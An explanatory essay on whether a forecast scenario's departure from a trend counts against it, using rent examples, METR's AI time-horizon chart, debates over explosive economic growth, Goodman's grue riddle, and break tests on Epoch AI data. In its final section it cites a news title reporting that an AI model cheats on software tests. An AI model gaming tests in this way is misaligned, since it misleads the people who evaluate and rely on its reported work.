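# Does a Departure from an Established Trend Count Against a Forecast Scenario?

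## The objection that a scenario breaks with the trend, and the reply that trends change

A forecast scenario describes how events might unfold over a coming period, such as what solar panels will cost in 2040, how many people will live in Japan, or what AI systems will be able to do three years from now. Critics often judge a scenario by comparing it with the past. If a quantity has grown by 3 percent a year for decades and the scenario has it growing by 10, they object that the scenario breaks with the trend, and its defenders reply that trends change. Both statements are usually true, but they don't settle the disagreement, because "it breaks with the trend" can mean two different claims, one much stronger than the other, and the reply answers only one of them.

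Suppose a tenant's rent has risen by 3 percent a year for ten years and is now 1,000 euros a month. That steady rise is a *trend*, a regularity in how a measured quantity has changed over a stated past period. If it continues for five more years, the rent will be about 1,159 euros. A neighbour predicts 1,500 euros by then because the city is building a metro station at the end of the street. Her prediction is a *scenario*, a described course of future events, which she may present as probable or only as possible. The *departure* is the difference between the scenario and what the continued trend would give, here 341 euros. The rent could reach 1,500 euros by rising about 8.4 percent a year from now on. Such a lasting change in a trend's rate or form is a *break*. The rent could also reach 1,500 euros without a break if the landlord renovated, immediately raised the rent by 294 euros, and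 then went back to increases of 3 percent a year. Such a sudden jump in level is a *discontinuity*.

### Two forms of the objection

In its strong form, the objection is that a scenario is implausible because it departs from the trend. This assumes that the trend will hold for the whole period, which the past record doesn't establish. In an epidemic, for example, cases grow exponentially at first, but as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes, growth slows and stops once almost everyone has caught the disease. Someone who predicts in the third week that growth will stop is departing from the trend, and is almost certainly right. The objection would lead us to dismiss that prediction, so it is a bad argument even if its conclusion is often true in other cases.

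*Forecasting When Pattern Changes Occur Beyond the Historical Data*, a paper in *Management Science*, criticizes the same premise in business forecasting. The methods of its day assumed that established patterns would persist past the end of the data, which the paper considers unrealistic for business and economic series. Its alternative combines a short-term and a long-term model and weights them according to the number, extent and duration of past pattern changes. On the 111 series from the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods, the paper reports better accuracy than the contest's best entrants. The method's proposers ran that test themselves, but the result suggests that forecasters can gain by allowing for breaks. The gain came from studying how often and how far patterns had changed before, not merely from noting that they change.

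The weak form of the objection claims only that the departure lowers the scenario's probability until someone gives a reason to expect a break. Part of the case for it comes from experience. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr writes that people who follow AI mostly begin by distrusting extrapolation, make their own implicit guesses, and then notice that the extended line has predicted better than they did. He concedes that his post illustrates the intuition more than it supports it, so this is testimony from someone inside the field. More generally, whatever has kept the rent rising at 3 percent (a clause in the lease, a cautious landlord) will probably still be there next year. The tenant can therefore learn something about next year from the record even if she doesn't know the cause.

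How much a past trend tells a forecaster is open to dispute. Take a start-up with annual sales of 10 million dollars that have tripled every year for four years. If the trend continued, its sales would exceed the output of the whole world economy, roughly 110 trillion dollars, within fifteen years. Nobody expects this, because everybody knows the firm will run out of customers first. The case shows that knowledge of causes can outweigh a long record. The weak objection allows for this, since running out of customers is a reason to expect a break. Critics of extrapolation go further and conclude from cases like this that a trend is no evidence at all until someone explains why it should continue. That seems too strong, since a lender who had to guess next quarter's sales would still do better with the trend than without it.

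The reply that trends change shows only that a break is possible in some direction at some date. The neighbour's scenario requires a large upward break soon. Her remark would equally support a prediction of a rent freeze, so it gives no reason to favour her scenario over other departures from the trend.

In arguments about AI, the reply that trends change usually comes from people who expect progress to stall. Their slogan is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that at first grow almost exponentially and then slow towards a ceiling. An Astral Codex Ten post accepts the slogan but denies that it shows a slowdown is due now. For example, United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the rates levelling off, but they kept falling. Birth rates must level off eventually, but the date of a projection is no evidence that they will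 do so then. The airspeed record did level off, at about 3,500 km/h, but the post argues that an engineer who knew the limits of ramjets and an economist who knew that no country would pay for a successor could have predicted this. According to the post, anyone who predicts a stall should either give a model of the process or, if the process is a black box, explain why the default should not be Lindy's rule, the assumption that something of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. The same requirement applies to anyone whose scenario has AI progress speeding up.

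### What the break does to the scenario's probability

The weak objection has a simple arithmetical core. Let S be the scenario and B the break that it requires. S cannot happen without B, so the probability of S is just the probability that both happen:

P(S) = P(B) × P(S given B)

The last factor is at most 1. So S can be no likelier than B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rent trend has a 10 percent chance of breaking in any one year. The chance that it breaks within five years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.4. If upward and downward breaks are equally likely, the chance of an upward break is P(B) = 0.2. Many upward breaks would be too small or come too late to bring the rent to 1,500, so let P(S given B) be 0.3. The neighbour's scenario then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. On the same assumptions, the chance that the trend breaks at some point in the next hundred years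 is above 99.99 percent, so it is almost certain that the trend will change, even though the scenario has a probability of only 6 percent.

The two sides can also use the split to see which probability an argument affects. A vivid account of what the metro station will do to the street bears mostly on P(S given B). If it persuades the tenant to raise that figure from 0.3 to 0.9, P(S) rises to 0.18, but it cannot exceed P(B), which is 0.2. Only evidence that a break is coming raises that limit, and nobody can consistently call S more likely than not while putting B below one half.

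The ceiling holds only if the scenario requires the break. If the renovation, for instance, gives the rent a 5 percent chance of reaching 1,500 when there is no upward break, that adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the total becomes 0.10. An objector who overlooks such a possibility will set the probability too low.

Continuing the trend is a forecast too. With a 10 percent chance of a break each year, the rent's trend has only a 0.12 probability of lasting twenty years. Even then, the rent would rarely match the trend line exactly, since no landlord raises it by precisely 3 percent every time. The other 0.88 is spread over breaks of every size and date, and any one of those courses, described as narrowly as continuation, may be far less likely than 0.12. Continuation can therefore be the best single guess and still probably be wrong. A critic who dismisses the neighbour's scenario because it needs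 something improbable, and then quotes the trend line's value for twenty years ahead as if it were settled, is relying on something improbable too.

How much support a scenario needs depends on what its author claims for it. Calling S possible means claiming that its probability is too large to ignore, and 0.06 can be enough for that, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. An author who calls S the most likely course must show that it is more probable than every alternative, including continuation of the trend. The think tank CFG has published a set of AI scenarios as possible futures. In one of them, companies adopt AI slowly and private money for huge training facilities dries up. This scenario also departs from a trend, in investment, so the objection applies to sober scenarios too. In explaining its methods, CFG cites an OECD working paper on foresight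 as a way to "explore multiple plausible futures". Showing that one of these scenarios will probably not happen would therefore not count against the set.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in November 2026, the blogger thezvi made this distinction about a much faster scenario. He put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at under 50 percent, though not far under, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He also wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when things take longer. These views are consistent. An author is inconsistent, however, if they present a scenario as the expected course and then, when challenged on the trend, say that it was only ever a possibility.

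### The time-horizon series

Many disputes about the pace of AI concern a single chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It plots the *time horizon* of leading AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, except for 21 tasks whose lengths researchers estimated. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. A curve fitted to a system's results gives its chance of success at every task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.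 The chart plots these horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady doubling forms a straight line and a break in the trend appears as a bend. On an ordinary scale, the early years would look flat, because horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours for the models of 2026.

The fitted curve has a compact form. If h is the system's horizon and t the length of the task,

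P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and σ gives exactly one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. A curve that steep gives a system about one chance in three on a task twice as long as its 50 percent horizon. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling every 207 days over 2019–2025, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240.

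In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyse 228 tasks and 26 AI systems from METR's later data. They point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not built into the method. They also find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight stretch of the chart therefore shows task length multiplying steadily, but not necessarily steady progress in whatever makes tasks hard.

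The slope of the trend line is known more precisely than the height of any point on it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the error is shared across systems, so if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every system's horizon comes out too long and the slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One new model above or below the line is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

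The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when the systems succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people do. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. The horizon can be very different on other work. METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, when METR's chart had already passed 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark badly misleads about both the level and the growth of real capability. OpenAI's figures support him on the level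 but are harder to interpret on growth, since the same success rate was 23 percent in March. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of 20 November added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful.

The slogan about sigmoids applies to this chart as to any other exponential. METR says it does not fit a sigmoid because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the early part of an S-curve is available. Extending the straight line still assumes that the trend will continue. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends it to tasks that take a working year and labels the resulting dates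 an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues". Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month for about mid-2029 and warned that the trend might change significantly before then. They expected that training systems to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed it up, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. These are reasons for a break of the kind the weak objection requires.

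## Deciding which trend the scenario departs from

The tenant had only one record to consult, ten years of her rent. Most scenarios involve several records, and a scenario can break with one trend while continuing another. The best-studied example is *explosive growth*, which Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in less than three.

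### Two records of economic growth

Income per head in the most advanced economies, usually represented by the United States, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Explosive growth would be an enormous break with that trend. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth rate of world output has risen. In the series that Davidson uses, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One more tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. Another century of 3 percent growth would depart from this longer trend.

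David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the long record, writes the acceleration roughly as

g = s × yᴮ

where g is the growth rate of output, y is its level and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he puts B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, and an endless series of such doublings fits into about 3.2 times the length of the first. Extended literally, the curve reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits and can still be informative before it reaches them. Roodman's model puts the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

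But the acceleration stopped more than a century ago. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the interval had shrunk by the same proportion again, growth would have reached 30 percent around 1940. Davidson acknowledges that models fitted to the long record predict much faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, so this one may too. Still, a defender who says that explosive growth continues the long-run trend needs to explain why a trend that has already broken should resume.

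The record people see may also affect what they forecast. Davidson consulted a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. The survey had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but included nothing on the earlier acceleration. Davidson suspects that they might have given explosive growth a higher probability if they had seen the longer record. That may be so, but nobody tested it, and the respondents presumably knew about the industrial revolution.

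### Why growth sped up and then held steady

Davidson explains both records with one mechanism. Before about 1880, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Any number of people can use an idea at once, which is not true of a plough. Doubling the workers and the tools therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns. In the simplest version, capital K is the only input, output is K^α, and society reinvests a share s of it. Capital then grows at the rate

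s × K^(α − 1)

As capital accumulates, growth speeds up if α is above 1, slows down if α is below 1, and stays constant only if α is exactly 1.

Around 1880, people in the rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population. This broke the feedback loop between output and population, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could do all human work would restore the feedback, because an economy can use extra output to build more AI systems, much as it once used extra food to support more people. Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century at over 30 percent, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI at over one third, which gives him a combined probability of a little over 10 percent.

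Davidson's explanation also makes the steady trend a less obvious default. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that a growing population, and with it a growing number of researchers, sustained the 2 percent growth in income per head, since each advance took more research than the last. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. If it does, the same theory implies that growth in income per head will fall below 2 percent. Extending the trend therefore gives a different forecast from extending the process behind it, even if AI has little effect.

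The evidence that population drove the early acceleration is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times. But growth rose faster around the industrial revolution than Roodman's model predicts, and most papers on very long-run growth attribute the rise to a single change in the structure of the economy.

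### Hanson's growth modes

On a third reading of the same history, the economy moved through separate *growth modes*, each with a constant growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) finds three in world output since two million BCE. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode, which is still replacing farming, has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a curve of continuous acceleration. However, it has more adjustable parameters, and the figures before 10,000 BCE rest on two population estimates. Hanson calls the data on the earliest eras pretty poor in the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*.

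If the next change of mode resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks. The revised version of the paper, Hanson (2000), claims only that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. Three earlier changes are a small sample, and one of them is the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The model has also been tested once since then. It predicted that the industrial mode's contribution would overtake the older mode's in 2020, when by its formula growth would be midway between the two modes' rates, at roughly 5.5 percent a year. World output has kept growing at about 3 percent.

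Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. If it came from continuous acceleration, as on Roodman's curve, a scenario of explosive growth continues the trend. On Hanson's account, which treats modern growth as a new mode, the scenario breaks from the trend, but such breaks have a few precedents, and the dispute is then about how often they occur.

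### The case against explosive growth

In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy debated the question with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and economics, in *The Great Inflection?* and pointed to another trend, automation. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, he notes, while American growth stayed near 2 percent. He explains this with a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which innovation requires many tasks and none can be skipped. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If every task also takes 1 percent more work each year because inventing gets harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or machines take over every task. Clancy expects neither soon because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks",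 such as clinical trials, licensing rules, growing seasons and a lack of training data.

Besiroglu replies that earlier machines replaced people in small segments of production, whereas the AI they are discussing could take over many tasks at once, and that investment can increase the number of computer chips far faster than the human workforce can grow. He thinks output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if humans still did a quarter of tasks. Clancy gave a 10 to 20 percent chance, and Besiroglu a 65 percent chance, that growth would run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI can do most or all human work. They largely agree about the economic record, and both accept that growth has accelerated before, but they disagree about whether AI is more like the electric motor or more like population growth.

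Clancy also distrusts economic models so far outside the conditions they were made for. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) develops this into a technical objection. If α in the formula above is slightly below 1, growth fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity, so the forecast depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Besiroglu and his co-author Ege Erdil had argued that new ideas make up for an α as low as 0.68. The essay casts doubt on whether their estimate of the return to research would hold with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. It also casts doubt on generalizing from one firm to the economy, since a pizzeria can keep reinvesting its profits in making more pizza only until its customers want hamburgers.

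The objection about α is reasonable, but it also applies to models of steady exponential growth. Davidson notes that most of these models need some parameter to take one exact value, and that theorists have struggled for decades to explain why it should. A critic who rejects the accelerating curve because it is fragile therefore can't treat permanent 2 percent growth as the safe assumption.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used simulations to try to settle part of the argument. In GATE, a model of AI and the economy built at the research institute Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks if the model includes cautious investors, underfunded research and workers who cannot change jobs. But GATE also predicted 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea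 and Ho call extremely unlikely, and put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, fifty times the largest commitments then under discussion. They conclude that neither confident dismissal of explosive growth nor confident belief in it is justified. That seems right, though a model so far off about the present adds little support for any particular growth rate.

### Choices that create or remove a departure

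One side uses income per head in rich countries and the other uses total world output, but the starting date matters more than the choice of series. Davidson notes that income per head in America, England and France also accelerated over longer periods. Either series shows fairly steady growth if the chart begins in 1900 and acceleration if it begins in 1500.

Even a single process can follow different trends at different times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how this could happen as AI takes over the work of improving AI. Progress is exponential while people do the research, superexponential as machines replace them, and then exponential again at machine speed until it runs into limits. An analyst with data only from the middle period would find superexponential growth and might predict well for a while, but would find exponential growth if the data came only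 from the period before or after.

How large a departure looks also depends on whether one compares levels or growth rates. Suppose a scenario has annual growth in income per head rising from 2 to 3 percent. The growth rate is then 50 percent above trend from the first year, but income is only 5 percent above trend after five years and 63 percent above after fifty. Critics and defenders can therefore make the same departure look large or small by choosing which figure to cite.

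The choice of vertical scale can even reverse which forecast counts as a departure. A trend that is straight on an ordinary scale grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that American productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts, with a single break in 130 years, around 1930. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year reaches 200 after fifty years, by which time it is growing at only 1 percent. Compounding at 2 percent would take it to 269. If Philippon is right, the conventional forecast of steady 2 percent growth is itself an upward departure from trend. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues instead that we should expect at least exponential growth by default, and gives long-lasting examples such as Moore's law, the repeated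 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Philippon's is the better kind of argument because he counts how often each model needs a break to fit the past, while a list of quantities that grew exponentially leaves out those that did not.

### Why past data cannot choose the trend

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations do not by themselves settle which pattern to extend to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes his example, which uses an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet an emerald first examined after the date would be green under the first hypothesis and blue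 under the second.

The same trick works on a growth rate. We could call a rent *steep* if it rises by 3 percent in every year up to now and by 10 percent in every year from now on. If a tenant's rent has risen by 3 percent a year for ten years, all ten years of bills fit the definition of a steep rent.

"Grue" and "steep" differ from "green" and "constant" in mentioning a date, but Goodman argued that this difference depends on the language one starts from. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need to mention the date to define "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that a reference to time does not disqualify a concept, since cosmologists reason well about what happened within 30 milliseconds of the big bang. Goodman's own solution was to prefer the terms people have used most in past predictions,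 a property he called entrenchment. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a reply published online in 2022, argues that this does not solve the riddle either.

A forecaster can use this result without settling the philosophy. The tenant's bills fit both a constant rent rise and a steep one, but the tenant's knowledge of landlords and leases favours the constant rise. Davidson's account of growth also has a grue-like form. It holds that growth is steady while extra output cannot produce extra workers, and accelerates when it can. Since 1900 this rule has fitted the data as well as plain steady growth has. The rule is not arbitrary, because its condition comes from an explanation that also covers the centuries before 1880. A scenario in which a trend bends in 2028 needs a similar reason for the change, one that makes sense without reference to the date.

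### Whether equal steps mean equal things

Economists roughly agree on what a dollar of output is, but measures of AI have no common unit, and people often infer more from them than they support. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's figure for task length, and infers that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". It then projects systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is correct, but a system that completes tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as capable. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress combined.

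Equal distances on METR's chart are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. They gave each task a difficulty and each AI system an ability, and let the chance of success depend on the gap between the two. They then used a flexible curve to convert the time people need for a task into its expected difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect assumes that this curve is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did, mostly because it did better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

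The unobserved part of the curve matters more for scenarios. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than the suite's 30 hours should follow the same trend. Going from week-long to month-long tasks might be a small step for AI or a very large one, and the trend line looks the same in both cases.

They also plotted the abilities themselves against release dates. After rescaling, the abilities almost coincide with METR's horizons on the logarithmic chart. The same test results can therefore be described as exponential growth in the length of tasks or as a roughly steady rise in ability, and neither description is the true shape of progress. People expect an upheaval when they hear "exponential" and more of the same when they hear "steady", even though both words describe the same systems' successes and failures.

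Composite indices have a further problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score by a similar method, but does not tie the score to anything outside the tests, such as human working time. The size of a point therefore depends on the curve the statistician assumes between ability and test results. With the usual logistic curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent correct on a test counts for as much as a rise from 88 to 95. A different curve might fit about as well and rank the systems in the same order, but make those two gains unequal. Similarly, diamond scores 10 and corundum 9 on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness because diamond scratches corundum, but the one-point gap does not show how much harder diamond is.

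An index of this kind can support claims about which system is ahead or when systems first passed a given score, but not the claim that capability will grow twice as fast as before, which requires a unit the index lacks. Comparing dates avoids some of this problem. A critic might say, for instance, that a scenario has AI reaching in 2027 a score that the trend would reach in 2029. But the 2029 date comes from drawing a straight line on one scale, and it would change if the scale were different.

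### From the measure to the outcome

Even if the measure is sound and its trend continues exactly, we may not know which point on the trend corresponds to the outcome people care about. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that extending a straight line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but objects that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to which real-world event. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity falls smoothly as models improve, but no one could have used it to tell how well a given model would play chess without running the model.

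The tenant knows her salary, so she can work out the rent at which she would have to move and use the trend to estimate when her rent will reach it. But no one has a comparable figure for the time horizon AI would need to run a research laboratory, the sort of event that scenarios such as AI 2027 describe. Economic output has the same weakness as a measure. Clancy expects that a few industries might see explosive progress and then shrink as a share of the economy, because their products would become cheap and demand would not keep up. A great change in what people can do might then barely show in the growth rate.

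This objection applies to both sides. A smooth trend may have abrupt consequences, so a critic can't cite it as proof that nothing dramatic is near, and a defender can't use it to predict when something dramatic will happen. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this conclusion to its own position, arguing that AI could kill everyone but declining to predict dates from such trends. Where a scenario's main event has no agreed value on the measure, only the measured part of the scenario can depart from the trend, and the step from there to the event needs its own evidence.

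### Fixing the trend in advance

With this many choices, anyone who wants a particular verdict can probably find a trend that supports it. The analyst should therefore settle the choices before calculating the departure. The series should measure the quantity the scenario makes a claim about, or the closest quantity for which data exist. It should start as far back as the same causes have been at work, according to an explanation the analyst would accept whatever it implied for the scenario. The best guide to the scale is a *hindcast*, which tests a method by forecasting past years using only the data available before them. The analyst should use the scale that would have given the smallest errors over periods as long as the scenario's. If there are still good reasons for using either of two trends, the analyst should report the departure from each.

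Explosive growth is a claim about world output, so frontier income per head is the wrong series to start from. If Davidson is right about the demographic transition, the trend to extend starts around 1900, and growth of 30 percent a year would be ten times the trend rate. The older acceleration then matters to the forecast only because AI might replace human workers and restart the loop. Before turning to theory, Davidson relied more on the recent record for the near future and gave the long one more weight as the horizon lengthened. Someone who prefers other choices can check whether they picked a starting date for the conclusion it supports by asking whether they would keep it if the scenario predicted a century of stagnation.

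## Checking whether the trend has already changed

Even a carefully chosen trend may be out of date. If a quantity began to grow faster two years ago, a scenario that continues the new rate departs only from the old trend, and a critic who compares it with the whole record will overstate the departure. For METR's time horizons, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, while Newsroom America gives the chart's doubling time as four months. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. A scenario with a 64-fold rise therefore matches the four-month trend but ends about six times as high as the seven-month trend.

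### One line or two

The usual test compares two descriptions of the same record. One is a straight line, y = a + b × t, where t is time and y is the quantity or, for exponential growth, its logarithm. The other is a line that bends once, at a date T:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T and adds c to the slope after T. The analyst tries many values of T and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

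The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero turns it back into the straight one. A better fit alone therefore proves nothing. It has to be better by more than two extra adjustable numbers would achieve on pure noise, and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) sets a price for them:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable values, two for the straight line and four for the bent one. The line with the lower score is preferred. With 17 points, each extra value adds ln 17, or about 2.8, to the score, so the bent line scores lower only if it cuts the sum of the squared errors by more than 28 percent. That penalty is probably too small for T, because searching many dates gives noise more chances to look like a bend than fitting an ordinary parameter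 does.

A bend near the end of a short series is especially hard to confirm. Suppose the tenant's rent rises by 6 percent this year after ten years at 3 percent. A line that bends last year will pass exactly through the newest point, but it would do so just as well if the landlord were recovering the cost of a new boiler and meant to go back to 3 percent. More years would settle the matter, and precision improves quickly as they arrive. If each point carries random noise of typical size s, the slope of a line through m evenly spaced points has a standard error of

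s × √(12 / (m × (m² − 1)))

per step. That is 0.71s for three points, 0.24s for six and 0.08s for twelve. Analysts often refuse to look for breaks close to either end of the data for this reason, which means that their tests cannot detect a break in the last few months.

### Epoch's tests of AI progress

Epoch AI ran this test on its Capabilities Index, the composite of many benchmarks whose units were questioned in the previous section. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a new record, and Epoch fitted its lines to those. The bent line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, about 90 percent faster. BIC fell from 50.4 for the straight line to 47.0 for the bent one. By the formula above, the bend cut the squared error by about 41 percent, more than the 28 percent needed for BIC to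 favor it.

This evidence is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI converts the gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who began by thinking a break three times less likely than no break should end up thinking it about twice as likely. The institute also resampled its data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better BIC in about 80 percent of the samples. The 90 percent range for the new rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and the range for the date of the break was March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of about 40 percent, starting in October 2024. The two series cover many of the same models, so METR's is only partly independent support.

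Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder test, a hindcast. Epoch fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated this. The curves were a straight line, a bent line, five smooth curves that steepen at different rates, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch tried the curves on four series: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

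On the first three series, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, although that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Fitting a hindcast only to earlier data does not prevent later knowledge from influencing the choice of curves. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Several steepening curves also did well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence that progress settled at a new steady rate. Extending a steepening curve gives a forecast of much faster progress than extending the second line.

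In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two lines and found slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Where reasoning models begin, their line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, so the data show a jump in level as well as a change in slope. The earlier test forced its two lines to meet, so it could only fit a jump as a steeper slope or an earlier bend. That may be why it dated the change to five months before the first reasoning model came out.

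### The time horizons behind the dispute

Much of the argument is about METR's series, whose values depend on which set of tasks METR used. In the table, the figures for the original tasks come from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data. The figures for the larger set that METR adopted in 2026 come from Lee, except the last, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

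| AI system | Release | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | about 3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | – |
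| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

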